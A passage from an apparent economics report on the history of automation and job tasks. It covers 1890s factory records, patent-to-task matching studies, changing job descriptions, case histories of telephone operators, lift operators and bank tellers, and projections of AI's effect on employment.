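### New tasks: supervising and inspecting

A third of the factories' tasks had no counterpart in hand production. Engineers and firemen, who looked after the steam engines, did 15% of these new tasks. Supervising workers and inspecting finished goods made up about 20%, and people mostly did this work without powered machinery. Atack and colleagues explain that factories needed supervision and inspection because no single worker or group of workers took responsibility for the result. For example, someone who only nailed on heels could hardly be held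 responsible for the whole shoe, as a shoemaker who made all of it would be.

For example, six men made a batch of 300 garden rakes in 16 operations. The first was cutting the iron with water-powered shears, which took one hour. The last was "inspecting rakes and overseeing the establishment", which took one man ten hours and used no tools.

The 20% figure includes packers and finishers, whose work is execution rather than oversight, and the paper does not give a figure without them. It is also a share of the new tasks only, so the whole group amounts to about 7% of all factory tasks. The new tasks made up a third of all factory tasks but only 16% of the working time, because many of them were short.

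Some of this checking already existed in hand production. Overseeing was the main activity in 169 of the matched hand operations, or about 4% of those whose verbs the 2022 paper counts. A craftsman working alone also looked at each seam as he sewed it, but nobody would have listed that as a separate task. Some of the new inspection was probably checking that makers had once done themselves and that factories gave to somebody else.

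A large workshop with the same division of labour but no steam engine would also have needed inspectors, and Wright's figures do not separate the effect of steam power from that of the division of labour. It is fairly clear, however, that by the 1890s factories had mechanised a large part of their execution tasks and added many checking tasks, and that machines that could inspect goods came later. A steam engine could drive a pair of shears but could not judge whether a rake was well made, so the new checking was left to people. A machine that can both carry out a task and check the result need not leave the checking to people.

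Inspection was still a separate task well into the twentieth century. In one New England shoe factory that the Bureau of Labor Statistics covered in 1923, inspecting the cut leather took 33 minutes for every 100 pairs, and the cutting department's foremen spent another 22 minutes. Together they accounted for 6% of the department's labour time. The inspectors were relatively well paid, earning about 76 cents an hour, compared with 57 cents for the department as a whole and 82 cents for the workers who cut the main parts of the upper.

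### Skill

Many people at the time believed that machines were destroying craft skills. Atack, Margo and Rhode tested this in *De-skilling* by sorting the 1,703 occupations in Wright's report by skill and comparing the workers who did each operation by hand with those who did it in the factory. Skilled workers, including the few white-collar ones, did 44% of the work in hand production and 13% in the factories. In 36% of the operations, the work shifted towards less skilled workers.

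Powered machinery explains only about 16% of this shift. The calculation is the same as for time. Power made a shift to less skilled workers about 10 percentage points more likely, and 55% of operations used it. The share of skilled manual workers fell from 44% to 8% in powered operations, but it also fell from 42% to 18% in unpowered ones. When Atack and colleagues added the division of labour and the scale of production to the analysis, the division of labour alone accounted for about 45% of the shift. The share explained by power fell to 8%, and the estimate was no longer clearly different from zero.

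Part of the result comes from the paper defining skill by the worker's occupation rather than by the task. A shoemaker working alone counts as skilled even while polishing a shoe. Giving the polishing to a lower-paid worker in a factory then counts as deskilling, although polishing may be as difficult as before. The figures are better evidence that factories stopped paying craftsmen to do easy tasks than that machines made difficult tasks easy.

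The loss of craft work also did not extend to the whole economy. According to *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, artisans' share of manufacturing jobs fell in the nineteenth century while the shares of white-collar workers and less skilled manual workers both rose. Across all US jobs, however, the low-skill share fell and the high-skill share grew between 1850 and the early twentieth century.

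The change in what workers learned is more worrying for oversight. A factory worker of the 1890s could quickly master one or two tasks and had little reason to learn how to make the whole product. So factories needed more people to judge finished goods while fewer people were learning to make them. IZA World of Labor describes a similar problem in training supervisors today.

### Limits of the evidence

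The products are not a random sample. Wright's staff looked for the most modern factories and the most old-fashioned hand methods, and they left out popular goods such as bicycles because nobody had ever made them by hand. If the difference they found were typical, productivity in US manufacturing would have grown by about 1.8% a year over the nineteenth century. Atack and colleagues put the actual figure at about 1.5%, so the difference is probably somewhat exaggerated. Some of the hand records also depend on people's memories of work they had given up long before, and the original survey forms no longer exist, so nobody can check the records against them.

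The report covers almost only production work. White-collar workers did less than 1% of the recorded work, because the staff who compiled the report did not record what bookkeepers did in the front office. The records therefore show that much manual work was already done with machines by the 1890s, but they cannot show that manual work was mechanised before clerical work, which the sequence claim depends on.

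They also give little evidence of the order in which manual tasks were mechanised. Each pair consists of two snapshots, on average 27 years apart and usually from different businesses. A task that used steam in the second snapshot could have been mechanised in any year before it. For shoemaking, the Bureau of Labor Statistics supplies a few dates from other evidence: the McKay sewing machine arrived in 1858, steam-driven shoe machinery in 1863 and electric motors in 1889. But Wright's tables list trimming and heel-nailing only as steam-powered tasks in 1895, so we can't tell from them which was mechanised first.

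## Patents matched to job tasks, 1850 to 2020

Patents have dates and cover inventions for offices as well as workshops, so they can help where Wright's tables cannot. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) compares about 12 million US patents with descriptions of what people did at work in each decade since 1850. It then uses the census to identify which occupations grew and which shrank. Bryan Seegmiller's expectation of a reversal is based on this study.

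A patent records an invention, which may come into use much later or never. In the discussion published with the paper, the economist John Haltiwanger gave the example of the barcode, which was patented in 1952 but took decades to transform retail work. Patents are therefore only rough evidence of the order in which machines became able to do different tasks. The census figures are evidence of the order in which jobs were lost. The study has no data on the step in between, when employers adopted each invention.

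### How the measure works

The economists had a language model summarise what each patented invention did, what was new about it and how producers could use it. The US government's first dictionary of occupations dates only from 1939, so they asked a version of GPT-4o with web search to list the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, except 1890, for which the individual census records are not available. It produced 84,393 task descriptions, about 14 per occupation per decade. The list for steelworkers in 1910, for example, includes unloading iron ore from railcars and operating the hoists that fed the blast furnace.

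Another program turned every patent summary and every task description into a vector, here a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the meaning of the text. The similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The closer this similarity is to 1, the closer the two texts are in meaning. A task counts as exposed to a patent if the pair is among the most similar 5% of all pairs. The economists set this cut-off separately for each decade's tasks, using patents from the twenty years before and after the start of the decade. Cut-offs of 10% and 1% gave nearly the same results.

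The exposure of task *j* is then the share of all patents from the next ten or twenty years that match it:

Exposure(*j*) = matching patents / all patents

For an occupation with *n* tasks, the economists calculated the average and the variance:

Mean = (1/*n*) × Σ Exposure(*j*)

Concentration = (1/*n*) × Σ (Exposure(*j*) − Mean)²

Two invented occupations with four tasks each show the difference.

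| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation A | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Occupation B | 17% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 0.0048 |

In the economists' model, workers in occupation B should fare better. If a machine takes over most of task 1, they can spend the time on the other three, whereas workers in occupation A cannot shift their time in this way. The paper contrasts the automatic telephone exchange, which took over most of operators' work, with software that fills in expense reports for academic economists, who would gladly spend the time on other work.

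Since the cut-off always selects about 5% of the pairs, a decade with many important inventions has about the same average score as a decade with few. The measure shows which tasks new inventions resembled but not how much those inventions achieved.

Most of the published matches are sensible. The method links a patent for a refrigerator to ice dealers, one for a washing machine to laundresses, and one for an e-commerce system to billing clerks. But it links a patent for a spindle for a cotton-picking machine to textile weavers, presumably because both texts are about cotton, although picking cotton is farm work. It also matches a patent for an early calculating machine to the accountant's task of preparing financial statements, though the machine probably helped accountants more than it threatened their jobs.

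The old task lists are the weakest part of the method. Schmidt and colleagues compared the model's lists for 1940, 1980 and 2010 with official descriptions and found them much more similar than lists for randomly chosen occupations would be. No comparable check exists for 1850 to 1930. For the tasks of a fireman in 1940, the model cited the city of Dayton's annual report for that year, but also Wikipedia and a modern jobs website.

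William Kerr, an economist who wrote one of the two published comments on the paper, worries that the model may use today's knowledge when it describes past work. If it describes the work of 1880 in terms of machines that came later, those tasks will match the later patents, and the measured exposure will be an artifact of the model's descriptions. Kerr suggests having people or other models check the lists for anachronisms. Katharine Abraham, another economist, proposed telling the model to ignore the official descriptions for recent decades and checking whether its lists were still accurate. Dimitris Papanikolaou, one of the paper's authors, replied that the model did not always follow instructions and that it was hard to know which sources it had used.

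### From manual to cognitive tasks

The same language model sorted the tasks into manual, cognitive and interpersonal. Manual tasks fell from about 88% of matched task-patent pairs in 1850 to about 60% in 2010, according to NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), a summary of the study. The cognitive share rose from about 8% to 36%, and the interpersonal share from almost nothing to about 5%.

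Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*, found a similar pattern with an earlier version of the method. Inventions of the 1880s, 1920s and 1930s related mainly to manual tasks, while those of the computer era related much more to cognitive tasks.

The technologies that contribute most to exposure also change plausibly over time. Woodworking machinery contributed most between 1850 and 1920, and software, networking and security systems contributed most after 1980. Drugs and advanced circuits are important fields with many patents, but they contribute little to exposure because few people's daily tasks resemble them.

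These figures support part of the sequence claim. Inventors turned to cognitive tasks later than to manual ones, but they kept working on manual tasks too. The shares depend on how many tasks of each kind are on the lists. Over the whole period, 45% of the listed tasks were manual, 34% cognitive and 21% interpersonal. If the lists for 2010 had the same mix, cognitive tasks matched patents roughly in proportion to their number, manual tasks about a third more often than that, and interpersonal tasks only a quarter as often. Part of the rise in the cognitive share could come from longer lists of office tasks in later decades.

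The study does not separate routine from non-routine tasks, so it cannot show whether machines took over routine cognitive work before other cognitive work. Schmidt and colleagues think computers probably replaced mainly the routine kind, but they base this on other research.

Oversight tasks fall into all three categories. The instructions to the language model listed inspecting equipment, structures or materials under manual work, monitoring processes and judging whether information complies with standards under cognitive work, and directing subordinates under interpersonal work. On this classification, a large share of the inventions after 1850 could have been relevant to inspecting goods, and very few to supervising people. But the study gives no separate figures for inspection, which is a small part of manual work, along with tasks such as moving objects and driving vehicles.

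### Employment in exposed occupations

To find out what happened to employment, the economists estimated this equation for each occupation and decade:

ln(later employment / earlier employment) = β × Mean + γ × Concentration + other factors

Occupations with a mean exposure one standard deviation higher grew by 11 to 13 percentage points less over the following ten years. With mean exposure held constant, occupations with a concentration one standard deviation higher grew by 6 to 7 points more, as the model predicts. The effect of mean exposure kept increasing for about five decades, which fits the slow spread of inventions such as the barcode.

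Inventors could be concentrating on occupations where workers are becoming scarce, in which case the scarcity would cause the patents rather than the reverse. Schmidt and colleagues therefore predicted the number of patents in each field from earlier breakthroughs in other fields, and the estimates hardly changed. For example, breakthroughs in information storage led to new computing inventions in the 1980s and 1990s, but the people who made those breakthroughs were probably not thinking about the supply of clerks.

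Exposure is still a poor predictor of employment growth in any one occupation. Growth over a decade had a standard deviation of about 75%, and the two exposure measures account for only about 2% of the differences in growth between occupations within a decade.

The most exposed occupations are also mostly manual, and manual occupations may have shrunk for other reasons, such as foreign competition. When the economists controlled for how manual and how cognitive each occupation was, the ten-year effect of mean exposure fell from about 13 points to 7. The twenty-year effect fell from between 21 and 24 points, depending on the method, to between 6 and 9, which is hard to distinguish from zero. This suggests that much of the original effect reflects a general decline in manual work, whatever its cause, though the economists call the reduction modest. Controlling for industry trends, which should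 capture much of the foreign competition, made less difference.

The results for 1850 to 1920 are weak. Exposure had no clear effect over twenty years, and the ten-year effect also became indistinguishable from zero when the economists used task lists from two other language models instead. Possible reasons include inconsistent job titles in the early censuses and the growth of markets as railways spread. The study therefore adds little about job losses in the period of Wright's factories. From 1910 onwards, all three sets of task lists give broadly similar results.

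The economists also estimated the effect of exposure separately for each kind of task. The table gives their ten-year estimates, each followed by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Exposed tasks | Effect, 1910–1970 | Standard error | Effect, 1960–2020 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | −1.77 | 0.40 | −2.57 | 0.33 |
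| Cognitive | +5.29 | 1.50 | −1.31 | 0.63 |
| Interpersonal | −1.07 | 2.75 | +0.69 | 4.17 |

Exposure of manual tasks was associated with falling employment in both periods. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with employment growth in the first period and decline in the second. Early office inventions such as the calculating machine seem to have made office workers more useful, while later software replaced some of them. These employment patterns are better evidence for the sequence claim than the patent shares, because they concern jobs and not just inventions.

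The later decline in cognitive work is less certain than the rest, since the estimate is only about twice its standard error, and it is weaker still over twenty years. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that social skills may offer some insurance against automation. They could be right, but so few patents matched interpersonal tasks that there was little to measure, and the standard errors are so large that the data are also consistent with a considerable loss.

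### Older workers

Exposure reduced the number of people entering an occupation, but people already in it also left rather than staying until retirement. Schmidt and colleagues found this by following age groups from one census to the next. Among people aged 46 to 65, one standard deviation more exposure went with about 11 points less employment growth over ten years, compared with people of the same age in less exposed occupations. The difference was 7 points for those aged 26 to 45 and about 2 points for those aged 16 to 25, though the last could be due to chance.

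These figures leave out concentration. When it is included, the gap between the oldest and youngest groups is no longer clear after ten years but is large after twenty, at about 53 points against 27.

The economists' explanation is that older workers have skills tied to older technology. A 55-year-old glassblower has more to lose from a glassmaking machine than an apprentice. Retirement could also explain some of it, because the exposed occupations are mostly manual and people may leave heavy manual work earlier in life whether or not anyone has invented a machine for it. The study allows for the average age in each occupation but not, in this comparison, for how physical the work is.

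### Core tasks and minor tasks

The economist Christina Patterson, who wrote the other published comment, questions how to interpret the effect of concentration. A language model asked to list an occupation's tasks tends to return ten to fifteen, whether the occupation is dentist or tollbooth operator. When Patterson asked for the tasks of a 1920s telephone operator, it listed twelve, including plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers. Most of these were parts of a single core task, connecting calls. An automatic exchange would therefore appear to affect many tasks a little, although it removed one task that made up most of the job.

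Exposure to an invention that affected only a minor task would look highly concentrated. Occupations with concentrated exposure may therefore have kept more of their workers because machines had not affected their core tasks, rather than because workers moved to other tasks. If workers can generally move to other tasks, they may keep their jobs even after AI takes over a core task, but they will not if they kept their jobs in the past only because the core task was not automated.

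RAND (2023), a report by an American research organisation, found that the tasks people do least often have the highest exposure to technology patents. Inventions that mainly affect minor tasks may therefore be common.

Lawrence Schmidt replied that splitting up an important task gives it more weight, because it then appears more often on the list. Papanikolaou added that related research using O\*NET's importance ratings had produced similar results. Schmidt's reply is a good one. Patterson's language model estimated that connecting and monitoring calls was about 80% of an operator's job. If this work fills ten of the twelve entries, it gets 83% of the weight, which is close to the estimate. But even perfect weights would not settle the question, because exposure confined to a minor task is still concentrated when that task is weighted correctly. To separate the two explanations, researchers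 would need records of how workers spent their time before and after a machine arrived.

Some inventions also affect employment without resembling anyone's tasks. Kerr gives the example of coal miners, whose jobs depend more on progress in solar panels and batteries than on mining machinery. But employment also grew faster in industries where patenting grew faster, by about 8 to 10 points over ten years for each standard deviation. Patterson points out that this growth could have come from different inventions than the ones that replaced workers. In the telephone industry, better long-distance equipment attracted customers but did not bring back the operators who had connected local calls.

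### Robots, software and AI on the wage scale

Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, used a simpler method to match patents with job tasks, treating three technologies separately. Webb extracted verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from patents and looked for similar pairs in job descriptions. For AI, this produced about 8,000 pairs from 16,400 patents, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*.

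Low-wage jobs were the most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI. In a later chart by Webb, which Kerr reproduces, exposure to AI peaks near the 90th percentile of wages. If robots, software and AI count as successive technologies, automation has been moving up the wage scale. This fits both the sequence claim and the weaker reversal claim, which is that better-paid workers are now affected first.

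Webb's scores are relative within each technology. They show which jobs AI patents match best, but not whether AI will affect well-paid workers more than robots affected badly paid ones. The work also predates today's chatbots, so its AI patents describe earlier systems. Those patents still matched well-paid jobs most closely, which suggests that the idea that AI most affects such jobs does not depend on experience with language models.

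### The projection for AI

Schmidt and colleagues used their model to project the effect of AI on employment over ten years. They assumed that AI would take over cognitive tasks that do not need long experience. If a person can learn a cognitive task in less than a year, they counted it as fully exposed, meaning that AI can fully replace labour in it. They counted cognitive tasks that take one to five years to learn as half exposed, and excluded those that take longer, along with all manual and interpersonal tasks. This makes about a third of all tasks exposed. They also assumed that the cost of AI would fall by 14% a year, as the cost of computers did between 1984 and 2015, for a total fall of nearly four-fifths over the ten years.

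The table shows the projected change in labour demand in each group, relative to its comparison group. The middle-wage manual jobs are those in production, transport and construction.

| Group | Compared with | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Most educated fifth of occupations | Least educated fifth | −0.65% |
| Managers | Middle-wage manual jobs | −0.59% |
| Sales workers and professionals | Middle-wage manual jobs | −0.29% |
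| Clerical and technical workers | Middle-wage manual jobs | −0.85% |
| Occupations with the most women | Occupations with the fewest | −0.53% |

For clerical and technical workers, this amounts to a relative fall of about 8% in ten years. The projected change would reverse a long trend. Between 1910 and 2020, technology raised employment in the most educated occupations by an estimated 1.1 percentage points a year relative to the least educated. It also reduced employment in middle-wage jobs relative to better-paid and worse-paid ones, a pattern known as job polarisation.

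The assumption about which tasks AI can do largely determines the direction of the reversal. An example with two hypothetical workers, each with ten tasks, shows this.

| | Accounts analyst | Builder's labourer |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks, under one year to learn | 4 | 1 |
| Cognitive tasks, one to five years | 2 | 0 |
| Cognitive tasks, over five years | 1 | 0 |
| Manual tasks, under one year | 0 | 6 |
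| Manual tasks, one to five years | 0 | 2 |
| Interpersonal tasks | 3 | 1 |
| Exposure if AI does only cognitive tasks | 50% | 10% |
| Exposure if machines also do manual tasks | 50% | 80% |

Under the economists' assumption, the analyst is five times as exposed as the labourer. If the rule about learning time also applied to manual tasks, the labourer would be more exposed than the analyst. The economists did not base this assumption on the history of patents, but they did use that history to estimate how readily machines in the model replace workers once they can do a task.

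Schmidt and colleagues also found that leaving out new products, or letting gains in one industry spread to others, made little difference. Replacing their rule with Eloundou and colleagues' published ratings of what language models can do nearly doubled the relative fall for the most educated occupations, to 1.21% a year. But those ratings are about language models too, so none of these checks shows what would happen if AI also took over physical work.

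This is Kerr's main objection to the projection. Companies are investing heavily in combining AI with robotics. A self-driving car, for instance, needs AI to deal with unusual situations on the road. Kerr agrees that AI alone would mostly affect well-paid work, but says that with robotics included "all bets are off". Old patents cannot show how soon capable robots will arrive. The projection is best read as a conditional claim that educated workers will lose ground relative to manual workers if AI takes over office tasks well before robots take over manual ones.

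The assumption about experience is also doubtful. It protects tasks that take people more than five years to learn from automation, yet AI already proves new mathematical theorems. Without this protection, the projected losses for the most educated occupations would probably be larger. As it stands, the model projects the largest fall for occupations with average levels of education. It also projects a loss for women, which Papanikolaou attributes to the large number of them in clerical and administrative jobs. The economist Michèle Tertilt found the projected loss for women surprising, because many women are teachers, nurses and carers, whose jobs seem difficult to automate.

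The model also leaves out new tasks, as Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot predict new oversight work like the work factories created in the nineteenth century.

Two of Kerr's examples suggest that oversight could either stay with people or be automated. If a school bus drives itself, most parents will still want an adult on board to look after the children, so the driver's job could become supervision. In a warehouse where people do only one remaining task, the owner has an unusually strong reason to automate it, because a building without people doesn't need aisles they can walk down or shelves they can reach. If that last task is checking the machines' work, automating it could be worth much more to the owner than the checker's wage.

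## Job records and histories of single occupations

Patents show what inventors worked on, but not what people did at work after the inventions arrived. Official job descriptions help show how work changed in the computer era, because the US government described many of the same occupations more than once. Histories of single occupations cover fewer people, but they can give separate dates for the invention of a machine, its adoption and the loss of jobs.

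### Job descriptions, 1960 to 1998

Autor and colleagues tested their theory about explicit rules with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the predecessor of O\*NET. Government examiners had visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. The economists chose one scale for each of five kinds of task and combined the ratings with employment figures. They ranked jobs from 0 to 100 on each scale, with the average worker of 1960 at 50.

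| Kind of task | Scale | Change in average score, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning | +11.5 |
| Non-routine analytic | Mathematical reasoning | +6.8 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |
| Non-routine manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | Fell in every decade |

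Routine cognitive and routine manual work both increased during the 1960s. Routine cognitive work began to fall in the 1970s, while routine manual work levelled off and fell only from the 1980s. This order doesn't refute the sequence claim, since factories had mechanised much of their manual work long before the computer era. Non-routine manual work fell fastest in the 1960s, so something other than computers was probably reducing it.

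Computers are a plausible cause of the other changes. An industry with 10 points more routine work in 1960 had about 13 points more of its workers using computers in 1997. The industries that adopted computers fastest also moved furthest from routine to non-routine work in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, but not in the 1960s. If a general trend towards office work had caused this pattern, it would have appeared in the 1960s too.

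The figures in the table reflect only people moving between occupations, but the work within occupations also changed. In 1976 the government's careers handbook listed typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers among secretaries' tasks. By 2000 it listed training new staff and doing research on the internet. Between 1977 and 1991, occupations that adopted computers quickly lost more routine cognitive work than others. The economists found no such relationship for routine manual work.

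The scales are crude, since a dentist needs nimble fingers but drilling a tooth isn't routine. When the economists combined each scale with several similar ones, the link between computers and less routine cognitive work was clear only in the 1990s.

One kind of oversight, supervising people, counts as directing, which grew. Another, checking a part against a tolerance, resembles the routine cognitive work that shrank. Neither scale measures oversight separately, but the records suggest that computers affected these two kinds differently.

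### The fall of middle-wage jobs

Much of the routine work was in factory and office jobs that paid middling wages, and the decline of these jobs contributed to job polarisation. The US figures below come from Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, and the wages are adjusted for inflation.

| Group | Typical hourly wage, 1980 | Share of employment, 1980 | Change per decade to 2018, in points |
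|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and executives | $22 | 12.6% | +1.06 |
| Professionals | $20 | 16.0% | +1.66 |
| Production workers | $16 | 16.6% | −2.12 |
| Clerical and administrative workers | $14 | 16.2% | −0.97 |
| Cleaning and protective services | $11 | 3.5% | +0.18 |
| Health services, such as nursing aides | $10 | 1.5% | +0.35 |
| Personal services | $9 | 4.3% | +0.63 |

Production workers' share of employment fell by about half in 38 years. Factory and office jobs declined together, while cleaning and caring jobs, which are also largely manual, grew. This fits a division between routine and non-routine work better than a sequence in which manual work is automated before cognitive work. Some groups fit neither pattern. Construction, which paid more than average in 1980, shrank, as did farming and mining, which paid badly. Imports probably also account for part of the decline in factory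 jobs.

*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen 2016) argues that computers are not a significant cause of polarisation. Bessen found that since 1980 occupations that used computers had grown faster than others, even among highly routine and middle-wage jobs. But he also found that these occupations took work from others. If a designer with layout software takes over a typesetter's work, for example, the typesetter loses a job because of computers even though typesetters never adopted them. Bessen's results are therefore consistent with computers causing job losses, but they suggest that the losses often occur outside the occupations that use computers.

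### Expert tasks and simple tasks

Autor and Thompson studied which tasks disappeared from job descriptions between 1977 and 2018. They matched tasks from the two years by meaning, much as Schmidt and colleagues matched patents to tasks. File clerks, for example, still sorted and filed documents in 2018, but they had stopped punching data onto cards and begun entering it into computer systems.

Routine tasks made up 50% of the 1977 list, 66% of the tasks that disappeared and only 17% of the new ones. These shares suggest that machines take routine tasks first, but the evidence is weaker when occupations with more workers are given more weight. Routine tasks then made up 42% of the 1977 total and 46% of the tasks that disappeared, so they disappeared only slightly faster than others. By this measure, the routine share fell mainly because most new tasks were not routine.

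A task can also disappear without a machine taking it over. Dispatchers stopped rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits because the telegraph went out of use.

The economists mainly wanted to know whether the lost tasks had required expertise. They gave a task a higher expertise score if its description used uncommon words specific to a field, such as "conduit".

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 |
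|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over routine tasks from both bookkeeping clerks and stock clerks. Bookkeeping clerks lost mostly simple tasks, such as recording transactions, and kept the problem-solving. Fewer people could do what remained, so wages rose and employment fell. Stock clerks lost some of their more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and shelving. More people could now do the job, so employment rose and wages fell.

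Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. When changes in tasks raised the expertise an occupation required by a tenth of a standard deviation, its wage rose by about 2% and its employment fell by about 5% over a decade, relative to other occupations.

The wage result is more convincing than the employment result. When the economists considered only the changes in expertise they expected from losing routine tasks, the effect on employment was close to zero. The effect became clear only after they excluded four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators. Their model assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines cannot do, and that may be least true of these four. Excluding them makes it hard to generalise about how automation affects employment.

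Still, the two clerk occupations show that employment can be a misleading guide to the order of automation. Someone who looked only at the number of stock clerks might conclude that computers had not yet affected their work.

Proofreading, an oversight job, also lost simple tasks and came to require more expertise. Its 1977 job description still included placing the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board. Taxi driving seems to have come to require less expertise. MIT Sloan quotes Thompson as saying that drivers once relied on deep knowledge of local streets. Satellite navigation replaced much of that knowledge years before any machine could drive a taxi, as Moravec would have expected.

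### Telephone operators

Early telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how AT&T, which ran most of the US network, adopted the idea.

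AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. By 1917 its engineers thought the equipment was good enough for large cities and expected it to reduce the number of operators needed by 70–80%. The company installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. AT&T converted its last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978, 89 years after Strowger invented the automatic switch.

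AT&T was slow to automate partly because the rest of its business depended on the operators. They timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped people who didn't know a number. Customers asked for an exchange by name, which they could not do with a dial with only numbers, so the company added letters. It also had to supply new telephones and directories, rewire its exchanges and teach the public to dial.

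Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can hold back a useful machine. In slightly simplified notation, the cost of one activity, such as billing a call, is

cost = 1 − (α/2) × (*s* + *t*) − β × *m*

Here *s* is 1 if a machine does the switching and 0 if a person does, and *t* is the same for the billing. Automating either task saves α/2. The term *m* is 1 if both tasks use the same method and 0 otherwise. Using the same method saves β.

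Suppose that α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The cost is 0.85 when people do both tasks. If the firm automates only the switching, the cost rises to 0.90, because the two tasks no longer fit together. If it automates both, the cost falls to 0.65, before it pays for the machines. The firm could therefore reject a working switching machine for years and then automate both tasks at once. These numbers are invented, and Feigenbaum and Gross did not estimate α or β for AT&T, but the model shows why firms may not automate tasks in the order that machines become able to do them.

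The other reason was that manual switching became much harder as cities and their exchanges grew. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 4,950 for 100 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some automatic switching, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500. The task was much the same everywhere, so cost explains this order better than differences in how hard the task was to automate.

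Nationally, job losses came later than adoption. The US telephone industry employed about 140,000 operators in 1920 and nearly 190,000 in 1930, although AT&T had by then converted almost a third of its network to dial. Growth in telephone use must have created more operator jobs than the machines eliminated. In smaller cities, however, which usually switched to dial all at once, the number of operators fell by nearly half relative to cities that had not switched.

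The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. They were older on average, perhaps because this work needed more experience. Telephone companies also employed more mechanics and clerks. The number of managers and quality-control staff grew too, though from a low base, while total telephone employment in these cities fell by about 30%. As in the factories that Wright's staff visited, oversight jobs increased when execution tasks were mechanised.

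Feigenbaum and Gross's companion paper, *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that telephone operators who lost their jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later. But young women in later groups were as likely to have jobs as those before them, because clerical and service work had grown.

### Lift operators

The lift operator is the standard example of an occupation that automation eliminated. Time reports that Bessen examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that only this one had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. According to Fox News, another 32 disappeared because demand fell and five because their technology became obsolete. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) gives boarding-house keepers and telegraph operators as examples.

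Fox News dates the automatic lift to 1900 and says that Americans took another five decades to become comfortable with it. If this is right, much of the delay came from passengers' distrust rather than the machine's limits. Operators had also greeted visitors and directed them to the right office. No machine took over these tasks, but ECN (2019) reports that receptionists and security guards did some of them.

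Bessen's count shows that automation seldom destroys every job in an occupation. People often cite it as evidence that automation seldom destroys jobs, but an occupation that loses 95% of its workers still counts as a survivor. Automation is also hard to distinguish from obsolescence. For example, telegraph operators lost their work when a new technology let customers talk to each other directly, and telephone operators lost much of theirs when customers could connect their own calls.

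### Bank tellers

US banks began to install cash machines, which paid out cash and took deposits, in 1969. Bessen found that the average city branch had about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. But branches with fewer tellers were cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of city branches grew by about 43%. Total teller employment therefore stayed above half a million. Tellers spent more time selling the bank's services and dealing with unusual requests.

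The number of tellers fell after about 2010, to roughly 350,000 by 2023, as customers moved to websites, phone apps and card payments and banks closed branches. This history shows that a job can survive one machine and later shrink because customers no longer need the place where people do it. The cash machine is therefore a poor example of automation leaving a job unharmed in the long run.

Job descriptions would have been a bad guide to what happened to bank tellers. Autor and Thompson classified every task in the tellers' 1977 description as routine. Someone applying the explicit-rules theory then might have expected tellers to disappear quickly, but they remained numerous for more than thirty years. The description may have left out the conversation and selling that later became more important.

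### How long adoption takes

How long employers seem to take to adopt a machine in these histories depends heavily on when one starts counting. Strowger's switch existed in 1889, but AT&T's equipment did not match operators for speed and accuracy until the 1910s. The first installation came only two years after the company's 1917 recommendation, and the last came 61 years after it. For most of the first three decades, the machine was not yet good enough for AT&T's large exchanges, or the company had not yet worked out how to use it.

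Automatic telephone exchanges also spread slowly outside the United States. Britain opened its first in 1912 and closed its last manual exchange in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991. State-owned postal services ran both networks, so the regulation of AT&T can't be the whole explanation. None of the three operators faced much competition, so the comparison can't show whether competition would have sped up or slowed the change.

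Telephone exchanges may not be typical either. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that farmers quickly adopted hybrid seed corn where it suited local conditions, because they could plant it without changing much else. They expect similarly quick adoption of machines that do a self-contained task, such as washing clothes. A famous case such as AT&T's shows that a delay of decades is possible, but not that it is likely. To estimate a normal delay, researchers would need a broad sample of inventions, including those that nobody adopted.

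For AI, the number of tasks connected to the automated one may matter more than the number of years. A program that flags suspicious card payments can fit into a bank's existing systems. A program that approves loans affects the bank's records, its staff's authority and its dealings with regulators, so it may take much longer to introduce even if it is equally accurate.

### The order within a job

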